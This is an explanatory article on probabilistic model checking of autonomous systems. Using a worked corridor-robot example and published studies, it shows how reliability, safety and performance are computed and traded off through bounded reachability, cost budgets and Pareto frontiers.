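# Quantitative Verification of Autonomous Systems: Estimating and Trading Off Reliability, Safety and Performance

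## What is quantitative verification, and what does it measure?

Quantitative verification, also called probabilistic model checking, uses a mathematical model of a system to calculate how likely the system is to behave as required and how much time or other resources it will use. The model includes the probabilities of failures and delays. A program uses the model to compute a figure such as the chance that a delivery drone reaches its destination within a given number of moves.

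Quantitative verification helps people decide whether to give a particular task to a particular drone, or to a software agent with access to a company's accounts. They need to know how often the system will finish the task, how often it will do harm along the way, and how much time, energy or money it will use. Safety requirements are often numerical from the start. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari et al., 2024) gives the example of a car that must have fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. A single demonstration drive cannot show that a car meets this requirement.

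### A robot in a corridor

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel down a corridor. A simple model of this task has three **states**: the robot is in the corridor, at the goal, or crashed. A state includes everything the model keeps track of, so choosing the states means deciding what to leave out. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck et al., 2026) gives the example of a children's board game in which the players must pick all the fruit in an orchard before a raven arrives. Each state includes the fruit left on the trees, the raven's position and the last throw of the die. It leaves out the number of players, because they cooperate and it doesn't matter who picks the fruit.

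In the corridor, the robot has two **actions**. The fast action takes it to the goal with probability 0.8, leaves it in the corridor with probability 0.1 (because someone stepped out and it had to stop), and crashes it with probability 0.1. The careful action takes it to the goal with probability 0.5 and leaves it in the corridor with probability 0.5. The run ends when the robot reaches the goal or crashes. These numbers are illustrative, and finding trustworthy ones for a real robot is a separate problem.

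If the robot always uses the fast action, the model is a **Markov chain**, a set of states in which the next state is drawn from fixed probabilities that depend only on the present state. The time the robot has already spent in the corridor doesn't affect these probabilities unless the modeller includes it in the state. If both actions are available, the model is a **Markov decision process** (MDP). *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) defines an MDP as a finite set of states, one of which is the starting state; a finite set of actions; and a function that gives the probabilities of the possible next states for each state and each action available there. Labels such as "goal" and "hazard" mark the states that matter for later questions. The paper's example is a robot on a grid of six cells, where an attempt to move east from one cell succeeds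 with probability 0.6 and leaves the robot in place with probability 0.4.

A **strategy**, called a policy in machine learning, is a rule that chooses the action in each situation. "Always careful" is a strategy. So is "careful twice, then fast", which needs a memory of what has happened so far. A strategy may also choose actions at random. Once a strategy is fixed, only chance remains, and the MDP becomes an ordinary Markov chain, called the **induced Markov chain**. *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues) points out that this step is needed before we can talk about the probability of an event. In the corridor MDP, the probability of a crash depends on the strategy, and it has a lowest and a highest value over all strategies.

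Finally, a **reward** is a number attached to states or actions and added up along a run. Despite the name, it usually represents something to be minimized. If every action has a reward of 1, the total counts steps. If the fast action has a reward of 3 and the careful action 1, the total could measure battery charge used. One model can have several rewards. Forejt and colleagues use a small MDP, much like the corridor, in which a system can attempt a task by a safe or a risky procedure. The safe procedure has a reward of 1 and succeeds with probability 0.3; otherwise the system restarts. The risky procedure has a reward of 4 and succeeds with probability 0.5; otherwise the system fails completely.

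### How to read a query

To put a question to the model, an analyst writes it in a formal language. The usual one is **probabilistic computation tree logic**, PCTL. It belongs to the temporal logics, which are notations for statements about what happens over the course of a run, and it adds probabilities to them. A typical query is

P≥0.8 [ F≤10 goal ]

and it is easiest to read from the inside out. "Goal" is a label on states. F means "eventually", and F≤10 means "at some point within the first 10 steps". P≥0.8 requires that the probability of this be at least 0.8. When the model is an MDP, the query carries a further condition that nobody writes down: it must hold under every strategy. Read aloud in full, then: whatever strategy the robot follows, it reaches the goal within 10 steps with probability at least 0.8.

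This is true for the corridor robot. Under "always careful", the robot misses the deadline only if ten attempts in a row fail, each with a 50% chance of success, which happens about once in a thousand runs. Under "always fast", it arrives with a probability of about 0.89, because a fast attempt is eight times as likely to reach the goal as to crash. No mixture of the two actions does noticeably worse. If the threshold rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the statement becomes false, even though "always careful" would easily meet the higher threshold.

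Kwiatkowska and colleagues distinguish verification of an MDP, which establishes that a property holds under all strategies, from strategy synthesis, which finds one strategy under which it holds. Which of them an analyst needs depends on who or what makes the choices. If the designer controls the robot's actions, one strategy that satisfies the property is enough. But the choices in an MDP can also represent things the designer doesn't control, such as the behaviour of an unknown component or the order in which two processors act, and then a guarantee has to hold for every possible choice.

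In practice analysts often leave the threshold out and ask for the number itself. Pmin=? asks for the lowest probability over all strategies and Pmax=? for the highest. To verify a "≥0.8" property is to compute the lowest probability and compare it with 0.8. (The computation works backwards from the goal, one step at a time.)

Two more queries from Kwiatkowska and colleagues cover most of what the rest of the subject needs. The first concerns a hazard:

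Pmax=? [ ¬hazard U goal ]

The sign ¬ means "not" and U means "until", so this stands for the maximum probability that the robot reaches the goal without entering the hazard first. On the grid, the robot can drive into the hazard cell and out again, so it can reach the goal without having avoided the hazard. In the corridor, a crash ends the run, so any run that reaches the goal has also avoided a crash.

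The second uses R, the operator for expected reward, with a reward of 1 per action:

Rmin=? [ F goal ]

This query gives the minimum expected number of steps to reach the goal. For the corridor robot the answer is 2, and "always careful" achieves it. The expected number for "always fast" is infinite, because one fast run in nine ends in a crash and never reaches the goal. *Quantitative Verification* (Kwiatkowska, 2007) states the convention that such runs have infinite reward. To compare only speed, an analyst should query the expected number of steps until the run ends, whether at the goal or in a crash. This is 1.1 for "always fast" and 2 for "always careful".

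### Reliability, safety and performance

These queries give reliability, safety and performance precise meanings. **Reliability** is the probability of completing the goal, usually within a stated number of steps. **Safety** is the probability of avoiding a harmful state. **Performance** is the expected time, energy or number of actions. In the table, G means "always", the counterpart of F, and P=? and R=? denote the value under the one strategy named at the head of the column.

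| Measure | Query | Always fast | Always careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability, 2 steps | P=? [ F≤2 goal ] | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Reliability, 10 steps | P=? [ F≤10 goal ] | 0.889 | 0.999 |
| Safety | P=? [ G ¬crashed ] | 0.889 | 1 |
| Performance, steps | R=? [ F (goal or crashed) ] | 1.1 | 2 |
| Performance, battery | the same, with battery rewards | 3.3 | 2 |

The fast strategy is more reliable than the careful one if the parcel is due in two steps, but less reliable if it is due in ten. Calling a robot "89 per cent reliable" therefore means little without giving the deadline. Safety also can't be calculated from reliability alone, because a careful robot that is still in the corridor after two steps has missed a two-step deadline but harmed nobody.

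The safety figure also covers only the harms included in the model. If the robot could knock over a visitor without crashing, the corridor model would not account for it, and its safety value of 1 for the careful strategy would not show that visitors were safe.

Other writers classify properties differently. In the older field of dependability analysis, typical requirements are that a network be available at least 98% of the time or that its mean time to failure be at least 200 hours. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) gives both as examples of properties spanning performance and reliability.

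### How it differs from ordinary model checking

Ordinary model checking also explores every state that a model can reach, but it gives a yes-or-no result, generally with an example run when something is wrong. For the corridor robot, it would show that a crash is possible and produce the run "fast, crash", even if the chance of a crash were one in a billion.

Requiring a property to hold on every run can also be too strict. The careful robot does not arrive on every run, because there is a possible run in which every attempt fails and it stays in the corridor for ever. That run has probability zero, so the robot arrives with probability 1, and for most purposes this is the answer people want. Kwiatkowska explains that, for reaching a target, "probability above 0" means the same as "on some run", while "probability 1" is weaker than "on every run".

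Like the older method, quantitative verification is exhaustive. It covers every run the model allows, including rare ones that a tester would probably never see.

### Why not simply test?

The great advantage of testing is that it examines the real system. It cannot be exhaustive for autonomous systems because people deploy them in too wide a range of situations, as Leahy and colleagues note. Testing is also extremely slow when the harm in question is rare.

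*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) gives the best-known calculation of how slow this is, estimating how many miles driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are safer than human drivers. In 2013, human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a car's chance of a fatal failure in any one mile is F, its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F) to the power n. To show with the usual 95% confidence that a car is safer than a human driver, n must be large enough that a car only as safe as a human would have a 5% chance of driving that far without a fatal failure. This gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F), or roughly 3 divided by F. With F set to the human rate, n is 275 million miles without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that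 distance.

That is the easiest case, since it assumes that nothing goes wrong. If the cars' death rate is 20% below the human rate, a test needs about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rate is only 5% lower, the test needs 215 billion miles. The claim that road tests would need "hundreds of billions of miles" comes from cases like this, where the improvement is small, and it is often repeated without mentioning that condition. More common events need far less driving. For example, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries.

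Ten years on, the record supports both halves of the argument. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had logged 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its cars had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance on the same streets, a statistically significant difference. The company says it still has too few miles to test deaths alone. The miles were also driven after deployment, and they combine many versions of the software because splitting them by version would weaken the statistics. They are good evidence about the service so far, but somebody deciding whether to release next month's version, or a new drone with no record, cannot wait for comparable evidence.

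Quantitative verification avoids the mileage that testing would require by checking a model instead of the system. Rare accidents often result from a combination of more common failures, which engineers can measure separately. Leahy and colleagues describe how engineers of conventional machines start from a target for the overall accident rate and work out how reliable the sensors, actuators and control system must each be to meet it together. A probabilistic model combines these component reliabilities explicitly. The result describes the model, and it applies to the real drone only as far as the model's states and probabilities are right.

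### Where the method comes from

The first algorithms date from the 1980s. According to the 2025 survey by Kwiatkowska and colleagues, they were mainly intended to establish the correctness of randomised algorithms, which are programs that make random choices, for instance to break a tie between two computers that would otherwise keep interfering with each other. PCTL followed in the first half of the 1990s, first for Markov chains and then for MDPs, partly to analyse the performance and reliability of computer networks. Later work added costs and rewards. Some of the early results were useful to other fields. In 2005 Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan used the method to check a conjecture about which starting configurations are worst for a network that repairs itself, and mathematicians took more than ten years to prove it. A study of fault-tolerant circuits found a flaw in an earlier analysis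 of the same design.

PRISM appeared around 2002 and is still under development. Storm is about a decade old and known for its speed. Both are open source and work in broadly the same way, which Volk and colleagues divide into three stages. First, the tool expands the user's compact description of the system into the full set of states and transitions. It then solves the equations that the query gives rise to. Finally, it can supply diagnostic information, including the strategy that achieves the best value. Interest in these strategies has grown as the applications have changed. Early users mostly wanted to know whether a finished protocol or circuit was good enough. In robotics, Kwiatkowska and colleagues report a clear shift towards having the tool produce the controller itself, with a guarantee on how it will behave.

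## How is the probability of reaching a goal within k actions computed?

The calculation works backwards from the deadline. When no actions are left, the probability of success is 1 if the robot is at its goal and 0 otherwise. When one action is left, it is the probability that this action leads to the goal. When two are left, it is the average of the one-action probabilities for the places the first action might lead to, weighted by how likely each place is. Each round uses only the results of the previous one, so a model checker can compute the probability for k actions without listing the possible runs, whose number can grow exponentially.

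### The recursion

Let V(s, k) be the probability of reaching the goal from state s within k steps. For a Markov chain, four rules determine it:

- V(s, k) = 1 if s is the goal.
- V(s, k) = 0 if s is a failure state, such as a crash.
- V(s, 0) = 0 for every other state.
- Otherwise, V(s, k) = Σ P(s, s′) × V(s′, k − 1), where P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ in one step and the sum runs over every state s′.

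The second rule also covers hazards that a robot could drive out of. Forejt and colleagues give the value 0 to every state that the query forbids, however many steps remain, so a run that enters one counts as a failure.

Suppose the robot's corridor gets busier, so that each try is less likely to succeed and even the careful action carries some risk. Every try now ends in one of three ways:

| Action | Goal | Crash | Try again |
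|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Careful | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.68 |

If the robot always uses the fast action, its chance of success with one try is 0.5. With two tries it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7, where the last term covers the runs in which the first try neither succeeds nor fails and the robot has one try left. With three tries it is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.78, with four it is 0.812, and with five it is 0.825. Each extra try adds less than the one before because fewer runs are still going.

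### Choosing between actions

In a Markov decision process the robot has a choice in each state, so the last rule needs one more operation. The model checker works out the weighted average for every available action and keeps the largest:

V(s, k) = max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) × V(s′, k − 1)

Here P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. Replacing "max" with "min" gives the lowest probability any strategy could produce. In the corridor, the maximum is the larger of 0.5 + 0.4 × V and 0.3 + 0.68 × V, where V is the best value with one fewer try.

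| Tries left | Fast now, then the best plan | Careful now, then the best plan | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.700 | 0.640 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.780 | 0.776 | 0.780 |
| 4 | 0.812 | 0.830 | 0.830 |
| 5 | 0.832 | 0.865 | 0.865 |

The robot should use the fast action when it has three or fewer tries left and the careful one when it has four or more. Compared with the fast action, the careful one lowers the chance of immediate success by 0.2 and raises the chance of getting another try by 0.28. The careful action is therefore better only if V, the chance of reaching the goal with the remaining tries, exceeds 0.2 / 0.28, or about 0.714. V is 0.7 when two tries remain after the current one and 0.78 when three remain.

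Choosing the best action for each round separately still produces the best overall plan, because once the robot is back in the corridor with four tries left, the best plan for those tries doesn't depend on how it got there. There are 32 ways to fix the actions for five tries in advance, and the recursion finds the best of them with five comparisons. For 20 tries, it finds the best of more than a million plans with 20 comparisons.

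Forejt and colleagues obtain the strategy from the same calculation by recording the best action for each state and each number of remaining steps. The recorded plan for five tries is careful, careful, fast, fast, fast. To follow this plan, the robot has to count its tries. If it can't, its probability of reaching the goal is at most 0.825 when it always takes the same action, and at most about 0.830 when it chooses between the actions at random, with fixed odds, before each try.

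The robot needs to count because there is a deadline. With unlimited tries, it should always be careful, and its choice depends only on its current state. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that such memoryless strategies are enough for reaching a target when there is no deadline.

*Efficient Algorithms for Time- and Cost-Bounded Probabilistic Model Checking* (Hahn and Hartmanns, 2016) includes a small model with a similar pattern. The model offers two options. The first is certain to succeed eventually but may use up budget, and the second has a one-in-four chance of succeeding before it uses any budget. With a budget of 0, 1 or 2 units, the highest probabilities of success are 0.25, 0.4 and 0.52, respectively. The best strategy is to use the first option until the budget is nearly gone and then switch to the second.

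### Best case and worst case

The value 0.865 is a best case, so it guarantees nothing for a robot that follows another strategy. To check an "at least" claim, we compute the minimum. Suppose somebody claims that the robot reaches its goal within five tries with probability at least 0.8, whatever strategy it follows. This is false, even though both obvious strategies satisfy it, "always fast" with 0.825 and "always careful" with 0.801. With "min" in the recursion, the values for one to five tries are 0.3, 0.504, 0.643, 0.737 and 0.795. The strategy that gives 0.795 is to be fast once and careful from then on. It takes the larger crash risk at the start and is then too slow to make good use of the remaining tries.

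A safety claim usually puts an upper limit on the probability of harm, so checking it requires the maximum probability over all strategies. To compute this, the analyst makes "crashed" the target, with value 1, and gives the goal the value 0. The highest probability of a crash within five tries is 0.165, under "always fast", and the lowest is 0.053, under "always careful". A claim that the robot crashes in at most 10% of runs, whatever strategy it follows, therefore fails. The same claim can be stated as a probability of at least 0.9 of avoiding a crash. Checking it then requires the minimum probability of avoiding a crash, which is 1 − 0.165 = 0.835, so the claim still fails. The lowest crash probability shows only that at least one strategy meets the 10% limit, though it is easily mistaken for evidence that the robot is safe.

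If the designer has already fixed the strategy, the analyst doesn't need either extreme and can compute the probability from the induced Markov chain. For example, a robot that can only be careful has a crash probability of 0.053 over five tries. The five-try plan with the best chance of success has a crash probability of 0.106, twice as high. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the designer weighs success against safety.

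Some models include both choices the robot makes, such as its speed, and choices it doesn't control, such as whether another vehicle pulls out. *Model Checking and Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, 2016) treats such a system as a game in which each state belongs to one player. The recursion takes the maximum in the robot's states and the minimum in the other player's. The result is the probability of success that the robot can guarantee whatever the other player does. This is a cautious model of other road users, who rarely try to make the robot fail. Probabilities describe their behavior better when there is good data on it.

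### Within k steps, eventually, and on average

With a limit of five tries, "always fast" beats "always careful" by 82.5% to 80.1%. Without a limit it loses by 83.3% to 93.8%.

| Tries allowed | Always fast | Always careful | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.780 | 0.643 | 0.780 |
| 5 | 0.825 | 0.801 | 0.865 |
| 6 | 0.830 | 0.845 | 0.888 |
| 10 | 0.833 | 0.918 | 0.927 |
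| No limit | 0.833 | 0.938 | 0.938 |

From six tries on, the careful strategy is more likely to have reached the goal. For a robot that never changes its action, the recursion reduces to 0.833 × (1 − 0.4^k) for the fast action and 0.9375 × (1 − 0.68^k) for the careful one. The first factor is the share of finished runs that end at the goal, which is also the limit that the probability approaches as k grows. The factor in brackets is the share of runs that have finished after k tries. The careful strategy has a higher limit but approaches it more slowly than the fast strategy, which gets close to its own limit almost at once.

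The bounded probability, F≤k, and the eventual probability, F, can therefore rank two robots in opposite orders. A program computes the bounded probability in exactly k rounds of a recursion. For the eventual probability, the most common method repeats the same recursion until the values almost stop changing, which can leave a numerical error that bounded queries largely avoid.

The expected number of steps is a third quantity, and it cannot replace either of the others. Runs in the corridor last 1.7 tries on average under "always fast" and 3.1 under "always careful". With a limit of five tries, 14.5% of careful runs are still unfinished after the fifth, even though their average length is below the limit.

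*Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) uses a commuter's journey to illustrate the difference between minimising expected time and maximising the probability of meeting a deadline. Driving has the lowest expected time, 33 minutes, but takes 71 minutes in heavy traffic. Cycling always takes 45 minutes. The train gets the commuter to work in 37 minutes with probability 0.9. If it is late, the commuter can wait, and it arrives within the next three minutes with probability 0.9. The train therefore meets a 40-minute deadline with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, which makes it the better choice for a commuter who needs to be on time, even though driving is faster on average.

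Volk and colleagues analysed a children's game in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. Under the best strategy, the players eventually win with probability 0.6314. Depending on how they play, a game lasts between 20.9 and 22.3 rounds on average. Neither figure gives the probability of winning within 20 rounds, so Volk and colleagues ran a separate query for every limit from 0 to 40 rounds. The probability must be zero for limits below 16 rounds, because the trees hold 16 pieces of fruit and the players can pick at most one per round.

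### What counts as one action?

The meaning of k depends on what the modeller counts as one action. In the fruit game, each round takes two transitions, one for the throw of the die and one for the player's response. A step-bounded query counts transitions, so F≤20 covers only ten rounds, which are too few to win, and returns zero instead of the probability of winning within 20 rounds. Volk and colleagues avoid this by giving each throw a reward of 1 and limiting the total reward instead of the number of transitions.

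The same problem exists in robotics, where it is harder to spot. A drone's flight controller may issue a hundred motor commands a second while its planner issues one instruction per waypoint, so "within ten actions" could mean a tenth of a second or most of a delivery. Software may also retry a failed movement several times before reporting failure to the level above. Someone has to decide whether these attempts count as one action or several, and whether waiting for a pedestrian to pass counts as an action.

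The definition of an action affects both the probabilities and the count. If one action in the corridor meant up to two fast tries, the chances of goal, crash and try again would be 0.7, 0.14 and 0.16 instead of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The recursion works with either set of numbers, as long as the probabilities and the limit k use the same definition. Two systems' k-step reliabilities are comparable only if an action covers the same amount of work in both.

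### Budgets of time, energy or money

Often the real limit isn't a number of actions. A delivery has a deadline in minutes, a battery holds so much charge, and a software agent may have a spending cap. The modeller then gives each action a cost, and the recursion runs over the remaining budget b instead of the remaining steps:

V(s, b) = max over affordable actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) × V(s′, b − cost of a)

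Counting steps is the special case in which every action costs 1. Suppose that a fast try in the corridor takes one minute and a careful one two minutes, and that a fast try uses three units of charge and a careful one uses one. A budget of 5 then has three different meanings, with three different answers:

| Budget | Cost of fast | Cost of careful | Best chance of success | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
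| 5 tries | 1 | 1 | 0.865 | careful twice, then fast |
| 5 minutes | 1 | 2 | 0.830 | careful once, then fast |
| 5 units of charge | 3 | 1 | 0.801 | always careful |

As with a step limit, the best action under a cost limit can depend on how much of the limit is left. Hahn and Hartmanns state that there is always an optimal strategy that chooses actions without randomization, based only on the current state and the cost accumulated so far.

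The traditional way to compute these values is to track the budget in the state. Randour and colleagues replace each state s with pairs (s, v), where v is the total accumulated so far, with a single extra symbol representing all totals above the limit. The goal becomes reaching the target with v within the limit, and an ordinary reachability calculation gives the probability. This can make the model much larger, since a limit of 500 turns each state into as many as 502, and a second budget multiplies the number again.

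Hahn and Hartmanns measured the effect on models of communication protocols. In one model, two stations share a channel and must both deliver their packets within 3,695 time units. The model has 96,000 states without this deadline. Adding the elapsed time to the state increases the number to 191.1 million, and this larger version took 18 minutes to build. For several other models, the tool could not build the larger version within its half-hour limit.

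They avoid the growth by working through the budget one unit at a time on the original model. The program first computes the chance of reaching the goal with a budget of zero. It then uses those results to compute the chance for a budget of one, since an action that uses one unit leaves a budget of zero. It uses the new results for a budget of two, and so on. At each level the program may have to run the recursion many times, because actions that use none of the budget can follow one another indefinitely. On the shared-channel model this method took 23 seconds and 66 megabytes of memory. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm (2020)* describes a similar series of smaller calculations in the Storm tool, extended to several budgets at once, so that an analyst can limit time and energy together.

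The computation for k actions also gives the probability for every smaller budget, so an analyst can use it to find the smallest budget that gives a required probability. Haase and Kiefer (2014), in *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, call this a quantile query and imagine a funding body asking this of a research project. Under its best strategy, the corridor robot needs four tries for a success probability of at least 0.8 and seven for at least 0.9. No number of tries is enough for 0.95, because the probability never exceeds 0.9375.

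The curve of best values is not always the distribution produced by a single strategy. Hahn and Hartmanns conclude that it is, because one table of actions, indexed by the remaining budget, serves for every limit. The corridor robot is a counterexample. It must start with the fast action to have a 0.5 chance of success after one try, but with the careful action to have a 0.865 chance after five. Each point on the curve is still correct for a robot that knows its limit in advance.

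Costs that aren't whole numbers need to be rescaled or rounded up. If one action costs 0.5 and another 1.2, multiplying everything by ten gives whole-number costs of 5 and 12, but also ten times as many budget levels to compute. Rounding up avoids this increase and gives a conservative result, because any run that stays within the limit at the rounded costs also does so at the true costs.

Even the methods that save memory go through the budget level by level, and this kind of effort has been proved to be sometimes unavoidable. A limit of one million takes seven digits to write but a million rounds to compute. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues, 2018) settled a question open since 1987 by proving that finding the best strategy for a given number of steps is EXPTIME-complete when the number is written in digits, so no algorithm can solve every case in time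 polynomial in the length of the input. Haase and Kiefer had proved the same for cost budgets. These worst-case results matter little for a robot limited to 20 tries, but they matter more when a modeller measures an hour-long mission in milliseconds, which makes the limit 3.6 million.

Hahn and Hartmanns also consider probabilistic timed automata, which model continuous time with real-valued clocks. The probability of meeting a deadline can still be computed for these models, as can the probability of staying within a budget if actions use the resource all at once. But if a resource drains at different rates in different states, as a battery does when a drone hovers or climbs, no algorithm can decide in general whether the probability of staying within the budget meets a given threshold. A modeller can avoid this problem by counting energy use per action or per tick of a discrete clock, but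 the model loses some accuracy.

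## How are reliability, safety and performance traded against one another?

No strategy for the corridor robot has both the highest chance of reaching the goal within five tries and the lowest crash rate, so somebody has to decide how to trade one against the other. **Multi-objective verification** computes which combinations of results a strategy can achieve.

The most successful plan makes two careful tries and then switches to fast ones. Moving the switch gives six plans:

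| Careful tries before the switch | Reaches goal | Crashes | Still in corridor | Expected tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (always careful) | 80.1% | 5.3% | 14.5% | 2.67 |
| 4 | 84.4% | 7.1% | 8.6% | 2.67 |
| 3 | 86.3% | 8.7% | 5.0% | 2.58 |
| 2 | 86.5% | 10.6% | 3.0% | 2.40 |
| 1 | 85.2% | 13.0% | 1.7% | 2.10 |
| 0 (always fast) | 82.5% | 16.5% | 1.0% | 1.65 |

Switching after two careful tries instead of three raises the probability of success by 0.2 percentage points and the probability of a crash by 1.9 points, which is about ten extra crashes for every extra parcel delivered. An analyst who asks only for the maximum probability of success gets the two-try plan and doesn't learn that the three-try plan is safer and succeeds almost as often.

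The plans in the last two rows have a lower success rate and a higher crash rate than the plan with two careful tries, which therefore **dominates** them. The other four plans are the corners of the **Pareto frontier**, the set of achievable results from which no strategy can improve one objective without worsening another. Choosing at random between neighbouring corner plans gives the rest of the frontier. If time also matters, the two dominated plans are worth considering again because they need fewer tries on average.

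### Prices, limits and the whole frontier

Two objectives can be combined into a weighted sum. Let c be the number of successful deliveries that would offset one crash. The robot's score is then its probability of success minus c times its probability of crashing, and the usual recursion finds the best strategy if a crash has the value −c instead of 0. On the last try, the fast action raises the probability of success by 20 percentage points and the probability of a crash by 8, so it improves the score only if c is below 2.5. The best plan is careful on every try if c is above 2.5, on four tries if c is between about 1.15 and 2.5, on three if it is between about 0.1 and 1.15, and on two if it is lower still.

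The designer has to set the penalty for a crash before seeing which trade-offs are possible. As the penalty changes, the result jumps from one strategy to another, and no penalty singles out a strategy with a crash rate of, say, 8%.

Organisations often have limits in mind instead of a weight for each objective. The analyst can then optimise one objective and limit the others, for example by finding the highest probability of success among strategies that crash in at most 8% of runs, which is 85.5%. To achieve this, the robot is careful on the first three tries. If it is still in the corridor, it takes the fast action with probability 0.58 on the fourth try and is careful otherwise, then is fast on the fifth if it needs another try. This strategy is a mixture of the plans with three and four careful tries, which differ only in the fourth try. Parker (2019), in *Probabilistic Model Checking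 for Safety and Performance Guarantees*, gives a similar query that minimises a mobile robot's expected time for a task while keeping the probability of success above a given level.

The same strategy has to meet all the conditions. In the corridor, one strategy succeeds in more than 86% of runs and another crashes in fewer than 6%, but no strategy does both. Two separate queries would not reveal this.

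It is easier to set a limit on crashes than to decide how many successes are worth one crash, but whoever sets the limit may not know how much it lowers the success rate. The full frontier shows this. With a crash limit of 7%, the best success rate is 84.3%. It rises to 85.5% at a limit of 8% and 86.3% at 9%, but only to 86.4% at 10%. It is therefore reasonable to debate whether the limit should be 7% or 9%, but there is little case for going above 9%.

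### How a program finds the frontier

*Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) introduced the first method for checking several probabilistic properties of an MDP together. In one motivating example, a server has two clients, and raising the probability that one always gets a response may lower it for the other. The method turns this check into a linear program, which maximises a linear expression under linear constraints.

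Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2011), in *Quantitative Multi-Objective Verification for Probabilistic Systems*, extended this to expected rewards, so that an analyst could set limits on time or energy as well as on probabilities. The unknowns in their linear program are the expected numbers of times the system takes each action in each state. Every objective and every limit is a weighted sum of these numbers. The solution also gives the strategy. With the 8% crash limit, for instance, the corridor robot reaches its fourth try in 31.4% of runs, made up of 18.2% in which it is fast and 13.2% in which it is careful. On that try, it should therefore be fast with probability 18.2 / 31.4, or 0.58.

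Their own example is a machine with two jobs to complete. A fast attempt takes one unit of time and 20 of energy, and fails one time in ten. A slow attempt takes three units of time and 10 of energy, and never fails. If the expected energy may not exceed 20 units, both jobs must be done slowly, which takes six units of time. Raising the limit to 30 cuts the expected time to about 4.5. The controller then attempts the first job fast with probability 5/6 and slowly otherwise, and does the second job slowly.

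Linear programs cope badly with deadlines, because they need a separate copy of each state for every number of remaining steps. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker (2012), in *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking*, replaced the linear program with a series of weighted sums, each of which the ordinary recursion can solve. This made the computation up to 150 times faster on their benchmarks and allowed models more than ten times as large. For the corridor robot, the procedure could run as follows:

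1. Count only success. The recursion returns the plan with two careful tries, which has 86.5% success and 10.6% crashes. No strategy has a higher success rate.
2. Count only crashes. The recursion returns "always careful", with 80.1% success and 5.3% crashes. No strategy has a lower crash rate.
3. Draw a straight line between these two points on a graph of success against crashes. Its slope is about 1.213, so use that as the price of a crash. The recursion returns a new point, the plan with four careful tries, whose score is 0.7584. Since this is the highest score any strategy can achieve at that price, no strategy can have a success rate above 0.7584 + 1.213 × its crash rate. This is a **bounding line**: the whole frontier lies on or below it.
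4. Repeat this for the gaps between neighbouring points. The gap between four and two careful tries yields the plan with three. The three remaining gaps yield nothing new, so the frontier is complete after seven runs of the recursion.

At every stage, the frontier lies between the mixtures of the points found so far, which are all achievable, and the bounding lines, beyond which nothing is achievable. After the third step, these limits put the best success rate with 8% crashes between 84.9% and 85.6%. If the designer had only wanted to know whether the robot could combine 86% success with at most 8% crashes, the program could stop there, because the answer is no.

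The procedure works because the set of achievable results is convex, or free of dents. A robot can choose at random between any two strategies and, by varying the probabilities, achieve every point on the straight line between their results. Each corner of the frontier is therefore the best result for some set of weights. With three objectives, the bounding lines become planes, but the method is otherwise the same.

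Large models may have too many corners to list. Etessami and colleagues constructed MDPs in which the number of corners grows faster than any fixed power of the number of states, even with only two objectives. They also proved that a program can compute a close approximation efficiently. Analysts can stop refining the approximation once the gap between the achievable points and the bounding lines is too small to affect their decision.

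### When should a robot check where it is?

Lahijanian, Svorenova and colleagues (2016), in *Resource-Performance Trade-off Analysis for Mobile Robot Design*, applied the method to a robot that follows a planned route through obstacles and decides at each waypoint whether to switch its localisation module on or off. The module, a camera with software, works out the robot's position accurately. Without it, the robot can still estimate its position roughly from odometry, which measures its own movement and uses much less energy. The three objectives are to maximise the probability of reaching the target, minimise the probability of a collision and minimise the expected energy use.

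The robot has only a probability distribution over its possible positions, and this distribution depends on everything the robot has done. Modelling every possible history would make the number of states grow exponentially with the length of the route. Lahijanian and colleagues avoided this because accurate localisation returns the robot's estimate to a known distribution around the current waypoint, so earlier errors no longer matter. Each state along the route needs to record only the current waypoint and the last one at which localisation was on. Three more states represent the possible outcomes of collision, reaching the target, and neither. A route with 26 waypoints gives 381 states in total.

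They computed the frontier for three simulated routes. These are some of the results for the one that passes between narrowly spaced obstacles:

| Schedule | Reaches target | Collides | Expected energy (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | 100% | 0% | 22,477 |
| On the frontier | 100% | 0% | 8,936 |
| On the frontier | 99.8% | 0.2% | 8,212 |
| On the frontier | 98.4% | 1.6% | 6,748 |
| On the frontier | 97.0% | 3.0% | 5,959 |
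| On the frontier | 91.3% | 8.7% | 5,060 |
| Always off (on the frontier) | 76.9% | 8.7% | 4,396 |

Leaving the localisation module on all the time wastes energy. Using it only near obstacles and just before the target takes 40% of the energy, with the same computed reliability and safety. Accepting a collision risk of 0.2% saves another 724 joules. Further savings require much larger increases in collision risk, and going from 3.0% to 8.7% saves only 899 joules.

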